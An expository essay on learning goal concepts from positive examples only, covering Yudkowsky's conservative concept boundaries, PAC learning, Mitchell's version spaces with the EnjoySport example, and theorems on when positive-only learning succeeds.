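# Learning goals from positive examples: lessons from version spaces and one-class classification

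## Goals as concepts learned from examples

Concept learning is the part of machine learning that studies how a program can learn a general rule from examples. In this field, a *concept* is the set of cases that count as positive. For example, the concept "prime number" contains 7 but not 8. The learner receives some cases, usually labeled as in or out of the set, and produces a rule for classifying the rest. Since about 1970, mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out in some detail when this succeeds and how many examples it takes.

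A person can give a machine a goal in the same way, by showing it some good outcomes and asking for more like them. The machine then has to learn a *goal concept*, the set of outcomes that would satisfy that person. But the outcomes it produces may differ from the examples in ways that nobody thought about.

*Conservative concept boundary*, a page by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, illustrates the difficulty with burritos. Someone shows a machine five burritos and five things that are not burritos, and asks it to make a sixth burrito. The result has to be a real burrito, not just something that looks like one, and it has to be safe to eat. But nobody has mentioned poison, and none of the five non-burritos contained botulinum toxin, so a rule that only has to separate the two groups need not exclude it. If a burrito containing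 the toxin is added to the negative examples, the machine may learn to avoid botulinum but still accept ricin, and a machine that has learned to avoid both may still accept radioactive iodine-131.

Yudkowsky proposed relying partly on the positive examples to rule out harmful burritos. None of the five good burritos contains poison, so a rule that stays close enough to them would exclude even poisons that the person never listed.

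### Between the simplest rule and the memorised list

In an example on Arbital, a person has a numerical concept in mind and answers seven questions about which numbers belong to it. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit all seven answers.

| Rule | What it accepts beyond 3, 5, 13 and 19 |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many numbers, including −1 and 9^999 |
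| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Nothing |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest rule, but it covers far more than the person confirmed. The list of four numbers covers only what the person confirmed, so it is useless to someone who wants a new number. The two rules in between are conservative in Yudkowsky's sense, because he wanted a boundary that is simple and also "classifies as few instances as possible as positive".

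Those two demands conflict, and the page gives no rule for weighing one against the other. Simplicity also depends on the terms a learner starts with. "Prime" is a single word for a learner that already has the concept, but four positive answers are weak evidence for a learner that would have to build it from scratch. Without the three negative answers, "all whole numbers" would also fit, and it is simpler than any rule in the table. With positive examples alone, only a preference for narrow rules keeps the learner from choosing one that is too broad.

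Choosing what counts as a case requires the same care. Two burritos can produce identical photographs even if only one is poisonous, so a conservative rule about photographs would not protect anyone from the poisonous one. Yudkowsky wanted to draw the boundary around the things that cause the machine's sensory data.

### Screwdrivers, and the unambiguous cases

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the problem remains with 20,000 examples instead of ten. A system receives detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and its task is to make screwdrivers. Its operators want a fairly average screwdriver, not an extremely tiny one, but tiny ones may be cheaper and easier to produce, and the simplest description of a screwdriver may well include them. A perfectly minimal concept would contain only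 the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. The system cannot copy any of these to the precision of the scan, so it may report that it is unable to make a screwdriver.

Existing techniques did not obviously solve this problem either. In generative adversarial modelling, one network makes objects while another learns to distinguish them from the training examples. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that distinguishing objects may be far easier than making them. If the system lacks the exact shades of paint on the original screwdrivers, everything it makes will fail the comparison. Another approach is to compress each example to a few important features and require similarity only in those. But the compressing network may have edge cases, strange objects that match the training data on every feature it kept.

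They also suggested defining the conservative concept as the set of cases that are unambiguously positive. One way to make this precise is to keep every candidate rule that fits the examples and accept a case only if all of those rules accept it. The resulting set is known as the closure. This definition gives an answer, but the choice of candidate rules determines most of it. In the number example, if the candidates are the three general rules in the table, they all accept 7, 11 and 17, and the person gets three new numbers. Adding the memorising rule to the candidates shrinks the unambiguous cases to the four examples.

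Taylor and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, and whether such concepts are a natural kind, meaning a group whose members share something beyond matching people's intuitions about caution. The number example gives some support to this doubt, because two of its rules look conservative and the seven answers give no reason to prefer one over the other.

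The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought the problem might not need separate treatment. In *To me, the most natural way* (2016), he proposed that the machine keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. Yudkowsky replied that the two might differ less than hoped. If the negative examples were stale burritos and the positive ones fresh, the machine might maximise its confidence by removing every trace of staleness and making something fresher than any real burrito. He allowed that a mixture of hypotheses could fix this if one of them was that a burrito can be too fresh, but he did not think it was obvious that the mixture would.

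A few days later, Christiano (2016) separated two situations in *It seems critical to distinguish*. In the first, people hope that the machine will extend the word "burrito" to new cases as they intended, and he felt hopeless about this. In the second, a burrito is defined as whatever some judge would accept given enough time, and people can run the judging process. In that case, if "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, a machine rewarded for satisfying the judge will learn it without special help. Yudkowsky asked about poisons unknown to the judge's builders. Christiano replied that the judge may need to be only modestly more capable than the producer. It could check perhaps 1% of the burritos, and so use 50 times the producer's resources on each check.

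Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone can build such a judge. A learner with only a fixed set of examples is in the situation Christiano thought hopeless, which is also the situation classical learning theory describes.

### The vocabulary of learning theory

The theory starts with a fixed *hypothesis class*, the set of candidate concepts a learner can consider, such as the four rules in the table. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, show why a learner needs this restriction. In their example, a learner predicts from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty, and tasty papayas make up exactly half of the range. One possible rule calls a papaya tasty only if it exactly matches one already found tasty. This rule makes no mistakes on the training examples, but it is wrong half the time on new papayas, however many training examples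 it uses. If the learner may choose only among rectangles (a range of colours combined with a range of softness), it cannot choose this memorising rule.

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true concept is in the hypothesis class. It holds for the table if the person was thinking of the primes from 3 to 19. It fails if the person meant those primes except 7, and all three general rules then wrongly accept 7. Agreement among the candidates is evidence only if the true concept is one of them. For example, if a class of burrito rules can't express toxicity, its rules could all accept a poisoned burrito.

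A *false positive* is a case that the learned rule accepts but the true concept excludes, as when the rule "all odd numbers" accepts 9 and the person meant primes. A *false negative* is a case that the rule rejects but the concept includes, as when the memorised list rejects 7.

The best-known guarantee in the field is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. It assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from some probability distribution, and it defines a rule's error as the chance that the rule misclassifies a new draw from that distribution. A hypothesis class is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm that, for any accuracy ε and confidence level δ, and given enough labelled examples, returns a rule whose error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm has to work for every distribution and every true concept in the class, with a sample size that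 depends only on ε and δ. The δ allows for the occasional unrepresentative sample, and the ε allows for details that even a good sample misses.

For a finite class the required number of examples follows from a short argument:

- Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. It classifies one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε.
- It therefore fits all m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm).
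- With |H| hypotheses in the class, the chance that any bad one fits the whole sample is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
- That chance is at most δ once m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

With 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 231 examples. A million hypotheses would require only 369, because the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

Many useful classes are infinite, and for those the relevant quantity is the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that a hypothesis class can label in every possible way. For example, consider the class of intervals on a line, where each interval accepts every number between its two endpoints. Intervals can label the points 1 and 2 in all four possible ways. The interval from 0 to 3 accepts both points, 5 to 6 accepts neither, 0 to 1.5 accepts only the 1, and 1.5 to 3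 accepts only the 2. Intervals cannot label three points in every way, because any interval that accepts the outer two also accepts the one between them. The class therefore has VC dimension 2.

The number of examples that PAC learning needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by ε. If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough for every distribution. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David put it, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." The class of all finite lists of numbers has infinite VC dimension, because for any labelling of any finite set of numbers, some list contains exactly the positives. The labels of half the numbers therefore give no information about the other half.

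For a goal concept, the PAC guarantee limits only the probability of error on cases drawn from the distribution that supplied the examples. If that distribution never produces poisoned burritos, a rule that accepts all of them can still have zero error.

### Which mistake costs more

PAC error also treats false positives and false negatives alike, but Valiant's founding paper did not. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, point out that this paper, usually credited with introducing PAC learning, described a different model. Its learner receives only positive examples, may ask whether a chosen case belongs to the concept, and must return a rule with no false positives. Valiant (1984) writes in *A Theory of the Learnable* that the learned expression "never says yes when it should not", though it may say no to a small fraction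 of the positive cases. He called this one-sided error learning. He ruled out false positives because the particular classes he studied could be learned without them, not for safety, and he remarked that other circumstances might favour allowing both kinds of error.

For goals, wrongly accepting an outcome can do more harm than wrongly rejecting one. A machine that wrongly rejects a good burrito loses one option and can usually make another, but a machine that wrongly accepts a poisoned one serves it and counts the task as done. A machine that searches for outcomes its rule accepts may also find false positives that random sampling would almost never hit. Taylor and colleagues therefore had in mind guarantees that a system makes zero significant mistakes after a certain period, which is a much stronger demand than a small average error.

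A heavier penalty for false positives affects training only through the negative examples in the training set. A commenter on Arbital's page read the whole proposal as a classifier with a penalty of 100 on its rate of false positives, 1 on its rate of false negatives, and a further penalty for complexity. If good and bad cases are equally common, such a classifier should accept a case only when the probability that it is good exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. But if there is no poisoned burrito among the negatives, accepting one adds nothing to the training loss. This supports another reply in the same discussion, which noted that every classifier is in some sense an attempt to avoid false positives, and that the real trouble is training data with ambiguities nobody has noticed.

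False negatives become the bigger problem when the system refuses too often. A rule that rejects everything has no false positives, but it is useless. False negatives are also serious when the system can achieve only a few good outcomes, as when it lacks the right paint, or when doing nothing is itself harmful.

The forum post *Learning a concept using only positive examples* proposes treating caution as a matter of degree. In its example, a machine learns a probability distribution over ordinary burritos, then makes burritos from a second distribution, limited to what its equipment can print. The post measures the gap between the two distributions in "bits of unnaturalness". With n bits, no burrito is more than 2^n times as probable as it would be under the ordinary distribution, so the expected harm is at most 2^n times the ordinary level. If one ordinary burrito in a million is printable,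 sampling from the printable ones introduces about 20 bits. The post judged this unlikely to be dangerous, although the bound allows a millionfold increase in expected harm.

A tighter limit gives a better bound but makes the machine less useful. Any new way of making burritos yields burritos that the old ways would hardly ever have produced, and many of these are harmless. A machine that had to avoid them all could be unable to act, and the post gives no clear way to decide which unusual outcomes are safe.

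## Version spaces and the most specific rule

The idea of keeping every rule that fits the examples dates from the 1970s. Tom Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977) presented an algorithm that finds all the rules consistent with a set of positive and negative examples. These rules form the *version space*, so named because each is a plausible version of the concept. The paper also discussed the algorithm's use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. Mitchell returned to the method in a 1982 paper, *Generalization as Search*, and later in a textbook.

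*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Mitchell's textbook (1997), explains the method with an example called EnjoySport. The learner has to work out on which days a man called Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Six attributes describe each day. The sky is sunny, cloudy or rainy, and the other five attributes have two possible values each, so there are 3 × 2^5 = 96 possible days, of which the learner sees four.

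| Day | Enjoys it? | Sky | Air | Humidity | Wind | Water | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Sunny | Warm | Normal | Strong | Warm | Same |
| 2 | Yes | Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Warm | Same |
| 3 | No | Rainy | Cold | High | Strong | Warm | Change |
| 4 | Yes | Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Cool | Change |

The hypothesis class contains only "and" rules. For each attribute, a rule either requires one value or accepts any value, written "?". For example, (Sunny, ?, ?, Strong, ?, ?) accepts every sunny day with a strong wind. There are 4 × 3^5 = 972 such rules. One more rule, written ∅, accepts no days, making 973 in total.

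### From specific to general

A rule h is *more general than or equal to* a rule k if h accepts every case that k accepts. In symbols, k(x) = 1 implies h(x) = 1 for every case x. If h also accepts some case that k rejects, h is strictly more general, and k is more specific. For example, (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) is more general than (Sunny, ?, ?, Strong, ?, ?) because it doesn't require the fourth attribute to be Strong.

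For some pairs of rules, neither is more specific than the other. "Sunny with a strong wind" and "sunny with cool water" overlap, but each accepts days that the other rejects. The ordering depends only on which cases the rules accept, so it exists before the learner sees any labels.

Mitchell's simplest algorithm, Find-S, uses this ordering to find the most specific rule that fits the positive examples:

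1. Start with ∅.
2. At the first positive example, switch to the rule that requires exactly that example's values.
3. At each later positive example, replace a required value with "?" wherever the example has a different value.
4. Ignore negative examples.

Find-S takes the first positive example, Day 1, as its initial rule (Sunny, Warm, Normal, Strong, Warm, Same). Day 2 is also positive and differs only in humidity, so Find-S replaces the humidity value with "?", which accepts any value, and the rule becomes (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, Warm, Same). Find-S skips Day 3 because it is a negative example. Day 4 is positive but has cool water and a changing forecast, so the final rule is (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?).

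Find-S can safely ignore the negative examples if the labels are correct and the true concept is in the class. The true concept accepts all the positive examples, so it is at least as general as the Find-S rule. It also rejects all the negative examples, so the Find-S rule must reject them too.

Find-S returns a single rule without indicating how many others fit equally well. Mitchell also thought it unclear why a learner should prefer the most specific rule over the most general one, or over something in between. For a goal concept, a learner has reason to prefer the most specific rule, at least when wrongly accepting an outcome is worse than wrongly rejecting one.

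### Candidate elimination

Mitchell's second algorithm, candidate elimination, keeps track of the whole version space instead of one rule. Listing all the surviving rules would be impractical for a large class of rules, so the algorithm stores only two boundaries. The *specific boundary* S contains the most specific rules that fit the examples, and the *general boundary* G contains the most general ones. Any rule between a member of S and a member of G also fits, because it accepts everything the member of S accepts, including all the positive examples, and rejects everything the member of G rejects, including all the negative ones.

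The algorithm starts with S = {∅} and G = {(?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?)}. For a positive example, it does the following:

1. Remove from G every rule that rejects the example.
2. Replace each rule in S that rejects the example with the smallest generalisations that accept it, keeping only those that still lie below some member of G.
3. Remove from S any rule that is more general than another rule in S.

For a negative example, S and G swap roles. The algorithm removes from S every rule that accepts the example. It then replaces each rule in G that accepts the example with the smallest specialisations that reject it, keeping only those at least as general as some member of S. Finally, it removes from G any rule that is more specific than another rule in G.

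| After | S | G | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ∅ | (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 973 |
| Day 1, yes | (Sunny, Warm, Normal, Strong, Warm, Same) | (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 64 |
| Day 2, yes | (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, Warm, Same) | (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 32 |
| Day 3, no | (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, Warm, Same) | (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?), (?, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?), (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, Same) | 28 |
| Day 4, yes | (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?) | (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?), (?, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 6 |

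After Day 1, a surviving rule either requires that day's value or accepts any value for each of the six attributes, which leaves 2^6 = 64 rules. Day 2 removes the rules that require normal humidity.

Day 3 shows that "every day" is too general. Seven rules with a single requirement exclude Day 3, but four of them also exclude a day that Aldo enjoyed. For example, requiring normal humidity excludes Day 2. The remaining three, which require a sunny sky, warm air or an unchanged forecast, form the new G. Day 4 then eliminates the forecast rule, because Aldo enjoyed that day and its forecast was changing.

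Six rules remain:

- (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?), the only member of S
- (Sunny, ?, ?, Strong, ?, ?)
- (Sunny, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?)
- (?, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?)
- (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?), a member of G
- (?, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?), the other member of G

The learner has not identified the concept, but it can already classify some new days. For example, all six rules accept a sunny, warm day with normal humidity, a strong wind, cool water and a changing forecast, so the classification is the same whichever rule is correct. The learner only needs to check the rules in S, because a day that satisfies all of them also satisfies every more general rule.

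The six rules split evenly on a sunny, warm day with normal humidity, a weak wind, warm water and an unchanged forecast. The three that require a strong wind reject it, and the other three accept it. The examples do not settle this case, so the learner could decline to answer. Asking Aldo about this day would also be useful, because either answer would eliminate half of the version space.

Of the 96 possible days, all six rules accept 8 and all six reject 32. They disagree about the other 56. The closure is the set of 8 days that all six rules accept, and the learner has seen only three of them.

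### Positive examples alone

Without Day 3, the learner would still raise S to (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?), but G would stay at (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?), because only a negative example can show that a rule is too general. Eight rules would remain: the six above, "any day with a strong wind" and "every day".

The closure would still contain the same 8 days. The learner could still answer "yes" or "don't know", but it could no longer answer "no", because at least one surviving rule accepts every day. This may be enough for a machine that only needs to identify which outcomes are safe to produce, and S alone determines which outcomes those are.

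Day 3 left the closure unchanged because "and" rules always have a single most specific member that fits the positive examples. In other classes, a negative example can enlarge the closure. Suppose each rule may contain only one requirement. The three enjoyable days then leave "sunny", "warm air" and "strong wind" as equally specific candidates, and only the 8 days that are sunny, warm and windy satisfy all three. Day 3 was windy and Aldo did not enjoy it, so it eliminates "strong wind". The learner no longer requires wind, and the closure grows to the 16 days that are sunny and warm.

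### Why the closure has no false positives

The guarantee takes two steps:

- If the true concept is in the class and the labels are correct, the true concept fits every example, so it is in the version space.
- Every rule in the version space accepts every case in the closure. The true concept is one of those rules, so it accepts them too.

This argument does not use probability. It holds even after a single example, wherever the later cases come from. Unlike a PAC guarantee, it also covers a machine that searches for unusual outcomes, because the closure contains no false positives as long as the two assumptions hold. More examples only make the closure larger, and how many it takes to cover most of the concept is a separate question.

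Mitchell used the same reasoning to define a learner's *inductive bias* as the smallest set of assumptions that would turn its guesses about new cases into logical deductions from the examples. Candidate elimination with unanimous voting assumes only that the true concept is in the class. Find-S has a stronger bias, because it also assumes that a case is negative unless its other knowledge implies otherwise. Both accept the same 8 days in EnjoySport, but they differ on the 56 disputed days. Find-S rejects all of these, though the examples don't show that they are negative.

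### One wrong label

Both assumptions can fail. Mitchell considers what happens if someone wrongly records Day 2 as a day that Aldo did not enjoy. Days 1 and 2 differ only in humidity, so the algorithm keeps only rules that require normal humidity. This removes the true concept from the version space, and no later example can restore it. Day 3 changes nothing, but Day 4, a humid day that Aldo enjoyed, eliminates every remaining rule. The empty version space shows that something is wrong, but not which label caused it.

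The opposite mistake is worse for a goal. Suppose someone records Day 3, the cold and rainy one, as enjoyable. To accept it, S has to drop its requirements for a sunny sky, warm air and an unchanged forecast. After Day 4, the rule is (?, ?, ?, Strong, ?, ?), which accepts all 48 days with strong wind instead of only 8 of them. S never becomes more specific, so further positive examples cannot correct the error.

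A correct negative example on another windy day would empty the version space and expose the problem. With positive examples alone, the version space can't become empty, because the rule "every day" always fits. The learner goes on accepting cold, rainy days with no sign of an error. One poisoned burrito among the good examples would have the same effect if the learner's rules had an attribute for poison.

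Researchers have extended the method to tolerate errors. In 1979, Mitchell described a version that allows for a fixed number of wrong labels. Hirsh (1994), in *Generalizing Version Spaces*, instead gave each piece of evidence its own set of admissible rules and had the learner keep only the rules common to all the sets. Doubtful evidence can then eliminate fewer rules than certain evidence does.

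This tolerance makes unanimity harder to reach because the learner keeps more rules. If the EnjoySport learner keeps every rule that misclassifies at most one of the four days, its candidates include (Sunny, Warm, High, Strong, ?, ?), which wrongly rejects Day 1, and (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, Warm, Same), which wrongly rejects Day 4. The only day both rules accept is Day 2. Allowing for a single wrong label therefore cuts the closure from 8 days to 1, so the learner can no longer accept any new day.

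### A concept the rules cannot express

The learner can also fail with perfect labels if its class of rules does not include the true concept. In another of Mitchell's examples, the concept is "sunny or cloudy". The learner sees three days that differ only in the sky: a sunny day and a cloudy day, both positive, and a rainy day, which is negative. An "and" rule can require one kind of sky or accept all of them, but it cannot accept exactly two. The most specific rule that fits the two positive days is (?, Warm, Normal, Strong, Cool, Change), which also accepts the rainy day. So no rule fits all three examples, and the version space is empty.

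Without the rainy day, the learner would not have detected a problem. Every rule that fits the sunny and cloudy days also accepts rain, so the closure contains a false positive. The proof fails at its first step because the true concept was never among the candidates.

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an example of the opposite error in *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*. Its learner predicts which articles a user will read from four yes-or-no features: whether an article is about crime, academic, local, or about music. After five examples, two rules remain, "crime" and "crime that is not local". Both reject every music article that is not about crime, although the learner has never seen one. The learner rejects these articles confidently because it considers only rules that join conditions with "and". If the user then reads one, no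 rule fits and the version space is empty.

### When the boundaries branch

The general boundary, G, can also become too large to store. Haussler showed in 1988 that G can grow exponentially with the number of examples, even for simple "and" rules, a result he recalls in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains* (1989). For example, suppose that cases have 40 yes-or-no attributes, split into 20 pairs, and that the one positive example has "yes" for all of them. Each of 20 negative examples has "no" for both attributes in a different pair and "yes" for the rest. To exclude a negative example, a rule has to require "yes" for at least one attribute in its pair. The most general rules require exactly one from each pair, so G has 2^20 members, more than a million, while S has one.

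This growth has little effect on a learner that needs only the closure. *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) describes a procedure that never computes G. It finds the most specific "and" rule from the positive examples, then checks whether that rule accepts any negative examples. If it does, no "and" rule fits the data. *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1992) represents the full version space without this growth by storing S and a list of the negative examples.

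Hirsh and colleagues (1997), in *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, went further and used neither boundary. They showed that learning with version spaces is equivalent to deciding whether any rule in the class fits a given set of data. This gives a direct test of whether a new case belongs to the closure. The learner adds the case to the data as a negative example and looks for a rule in the class that still fits. If there is none, every rule that fitted the original data accepts the case, so it belongs to the closure.

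Finding S becomes the harder problem when a case consists of several objects. The classic example is an arch of three blocks, in which two posts stand apart and support the third. To compare two arches, a learner has to match each block in the first with a block in the second, and different matches lead to different rules.

There may be more than one most specific rule, even when each scene has only two objects. Suppose one positive scene contains a large red object and a small blue one, and another contains a small red object and a large blue one. If the learner matches the objects by colour, the most specific rule is "a red object and a blue object". If it matches them by size, the rule is "a large object and a small object". Neither rule is more general than the other, so S contains both. If every scene has exactly two objects, only the two examples satisfy both rules. An algorithm that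 followed one match would accept two more scenes, but the examples give no reason to prefer that match.

Haussler proved that S and G can both grow exponentially in scenes like these, with two objects, yes-or-no attributes and no relations between the objects. Even deciding whether any rule fits the examples is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm does it quickly in every large case. A single most specific rule is therefore guaranteed only for some classes of rules. Other classes can have no most specific rule at all. For example, if the rules are intervals that exclude their endpoints, any interval that fits the examples can be made slightly smaller and still fit them.

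### Why a learner needs a bias

The obvious remedy for a class that is too narrow is to allow every possible rule. EnjoySport has 2^96 possible sets of days, roughly 8 × 10^28, and the "and" rules cover only 973 of them. If the learner may choose any set, the true concept is always a candidate, so correct labels are enough to prove that the closure has no false positives.

But the closure then contains only the positive examples. Any rule that fits the examples still fits if its answer is changed only for a day the learner has not seen. The surviving rules therefore come in pairs that differ only on that day, so exactly half of them accept it and a vote among them ties. S accepts only the positive examples, and G rejects only the negative ones. Mitchell concluded that a learner without prior assumptions "has no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances".

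The closure can shrink to just the examples even when the class leaves out many sets. Each learner in the next table has seen the same four days.

| Rules the learner may consider | Days in the closure |
|---|---|
| One requirement | 16 |
| Any number of requirements joined by "and" | 8 |
| Two "and" rules joined by "or" | 3 |
| Every set of days | 3 |

The third class contains fewer than half a million rules, but one of them is "(Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, Warm, Same) or exactly Day 4". This rule accepts only the three enjoyable days, so the rules that fit the examples cannot all accept any other day. Further positive examples would force the rules in this class to generalise again, which no number of examples could do if every set of days were allowed as a rule.

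The designer of a goal concept therefore faces a tradeoff in choosing how rich a class of rules to use. A richer class is more likely to contain what the person wants, so the guarantee is more likely to hold, but it also leaves fewer new cases that all the rules accept. The designer cannot use the examples to decide how rich the class should be, because what they imply about new cases depends on that choice.

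### The description language carries part of the goal

"Narrowest" therefore has a useful meaning only within a chosen description language. Counting the cases a rule accepts is not a neutral standard, because the memorised list always accepts the fewest.

The attributes are part of this language. An exercise in Mitchell's chapter adds a seventh attribute, the strength of the water current, to EnjoySport. Suppose the current was light on all three enjoyable days. A learner that records the current will require a light one, so it will reject a day with a dangerous current even though none of its examples included such a day. A learner without this attribute will accept that day if the other six attributes fit.

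The burrito case works the same way. Five good burritos are enough to make "not toxic" a requirement, provided the description of a burrito includes whether it is toxic. More good burritos can't make up for leaving that out of the description.

The most specific rule requires every recorded attribute value that the positive examples share, even by coincidence, so recording everything is not a solution. If the three enjoyable days were all Saturdays and the learner recorded the day of the week, it would accept only Saturdays. The choice of attributes therefore determines which similarities can become requirements. More varied examples remove coincidental requirements, but in Haussler's analysis, the number of examples that suffices for the most specific "and" rule grows at least linearly with the number of attributes.

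The most specific rule also depends on how the language groups values. In one of Haussler's examples, the values of the attribute "shape" form a tree, with triangle, square and hexagon under "polygon", and circle outside it. If the positive examples are a triangle and a square, the most specific rule requires a polygon, so it accepts hexagons and rejects circles. Without the word "polygon", the most specific "and" rule for these examples would accept any shape. Similarly, in the "sunny or cloudy" example, if the language had "dry" as a heading for sunny and cloudy skies, S would require a dry sky and reject the rainy day without a negative example.

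Someone has to add that word to the language. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, noted that a learner cannot learn a concept that its language cannot describe. They suggested a framework for extending the language automatically, using several sources of knowledge to identify plausible additions. An empty version space would be a natural signal that the language needs an addition. But a learner that has seen only sunny and cloudy days never gets this signal, because a rule that accepts any sky fits all of its examples.

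## Which concepts positive examples can teach, and how many they take

The closure can have no false positives and still reject nearly every good case. After one enjoyable day, for example, the closure of the "and" rules in EnjoySport contains only that day. To be useful as a goal, the closure has to grow until it covers most of the concept. A few hundred examples are enough for some classes, but no number is enough for others that look just as simple.

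### The tightest box

Suppose a person will accept any burrito whose weight and temperature are both within certain limits. The person gives examples of acceptable burritos without stating the four limits. On a graph of weight against temperature, the acceptable burritos fill a rectangle. With n measurements instead of two, the concept is an n-dimensional box with 2n sides.

The learner returns the tightest box around the examples, so its limits are the smallest and largest values it has seen. Every box that fits the examples contains this one, which makes it the closure, so it has no false positives. Its false negatives are the good cases in the gaps between the tightest box and the true one. A standard textbook argument shows how many examples make these gaps small:

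- Assume that the examples come independently from some distribution over the good cases. Inside the true box, mark off a strip along each of the 2n sides, just wide enough to hold a fraction ε/2n of that distribution.
- If an example lands in a strip, the tightest box extends into it, so the gap on that side holds at most ε/2n of the good cases. If every strip receives an example, all the gaps together hold at most ε.
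- All m examples miss a particular strip with probability (1 − ε/2n)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm/2n).
- The chance that they miss at least one of the 2n strips is therefore at most 2n · e^(−εm/2n). This is at most δ once m ≥ (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ).

For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 351 examples for two measurements and about 33,200 for 100. With that many examples, there is at least a 95% chance that the learned box accepts at least 95% of the good cases from the same distribution.

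These numbers are enough for every distribution, and many distributions need fewer. If 100 measurements vary independently and evenly between their limits, the box is expected to reject about 43% of good cases after 351 examples and 5% after about 3,900. The examples cover nearly the full range of each measurement, but the box rejects a new case if even one of its 100 measurements falls outside the range the examples covered.

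Wherever two boxes overlap, the overlap is also a box. Learning theorists call a class with this property *intersection-closed*, and the "and" rules have it too. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) cites a sharper bound for such classes. If the VC dimension is d (2n for boxes), the closure needs a number of examples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. Apart from a constant factor, no learner can do better on every distribution, even with negative examples.

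### The intersection class

In many other classes, the overlap of two hypotheses is not a hypothesis in the class. The *intersection class* contains every overlap of finitely many hypotheses, and its VC dimension determines whether positive examples are enough.

In the general theory, cases come from a distribution that includes good and bad ones. The learner sees only the good ones, but its error is the chance that it misclassifies a new case, good or bad. It may return any rule, including one outside the class being learned. Under these conditions, a class is learnable from positive examples alone exactly when its intersection class has finite VC dimension.

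Natarajan began work on this theorem in 1987 with learners that must return a rule from the class and make no false positives. Gereb-Graus (in a 1989 thesis), Shvaytser (in *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples*, 1990) and Kivinen (1995) extended the analysis to learners that may return any rule, and bounded the number of examples they need. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) write in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* that "almost no interesting classes" pass the theorem's test.

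One direction of the theorem can be proved using the closure, which is an overlap of hypotheses. If the class of all such overlaps has finite VC dimension, the usual PAC argument applies. A rule from that class that accepts every good example in a large sample will probably accept most new good cases too. The closure accepts no bad cases, so its total error is then small.

Hanneke and colleagues also point out that a learner with no false positives cannot accept more than the closure. Any case outside the closure is bad under some hypothesis that still fits the examples, and that hypothesis might be the true one.

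The other direction says that if the intersection class has infinite VC dimension, every learner fails. A very small class shows why.

### A single unstated prohibition

Suppose a guest will eat any filling, except perhaps one. The hypothesis class contains the rule "every filling is allowed" and, for each filling x, the rule "every filling except x is allowed". Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule in the class rejects two fillings.

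With labelled examples, this concept is easy to learn. The learner accepts everything until it sees a bad case, then rejects that case. If the forbidden filling makes up more than 5% of orders, the probability that 60 labelled orders include it is over 95%. If it is rarer, accepting everything has an error of at most 5%.

Good examples, however, never include the forbidden filling. They show that the guest likes the fillings served so far, but any other filling might be the forbidden one. The closure is therefore the list of fillings already served, and a learner that accepts any other is guessing.

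Suppose there are 1,000 fillings, one of them forbidden. Half of all orders are for the forbidden one, and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining 999. After 100 good examples, at least 900 fillings are still unseen, and nothing distinguishes the forbidden one from the other unseen fillings.

- If the learner accepts all the unseen fillings, it accepts the forbidden one, and its error is 50%.
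- If it rejects them all, it wrongly rejects at least 899 of the 999 allowed fillings, and its error is at least 45%.
- If it accepts some and rejects others, its expected error lies between those two figures.

A few thousand examples would solve this problem, because the guest would have tried nearly all the allowed fillings. But if there are infinitely many possible cases, there is always a version of the problem with ten times as many cases as the learner has examples, so no sample size is enough for every distribution. Hanneke and colleagues show that the class remains unlearnable in Valiant's model, where the learner may also ask about cases of its choice, because each question tells it about only one case.

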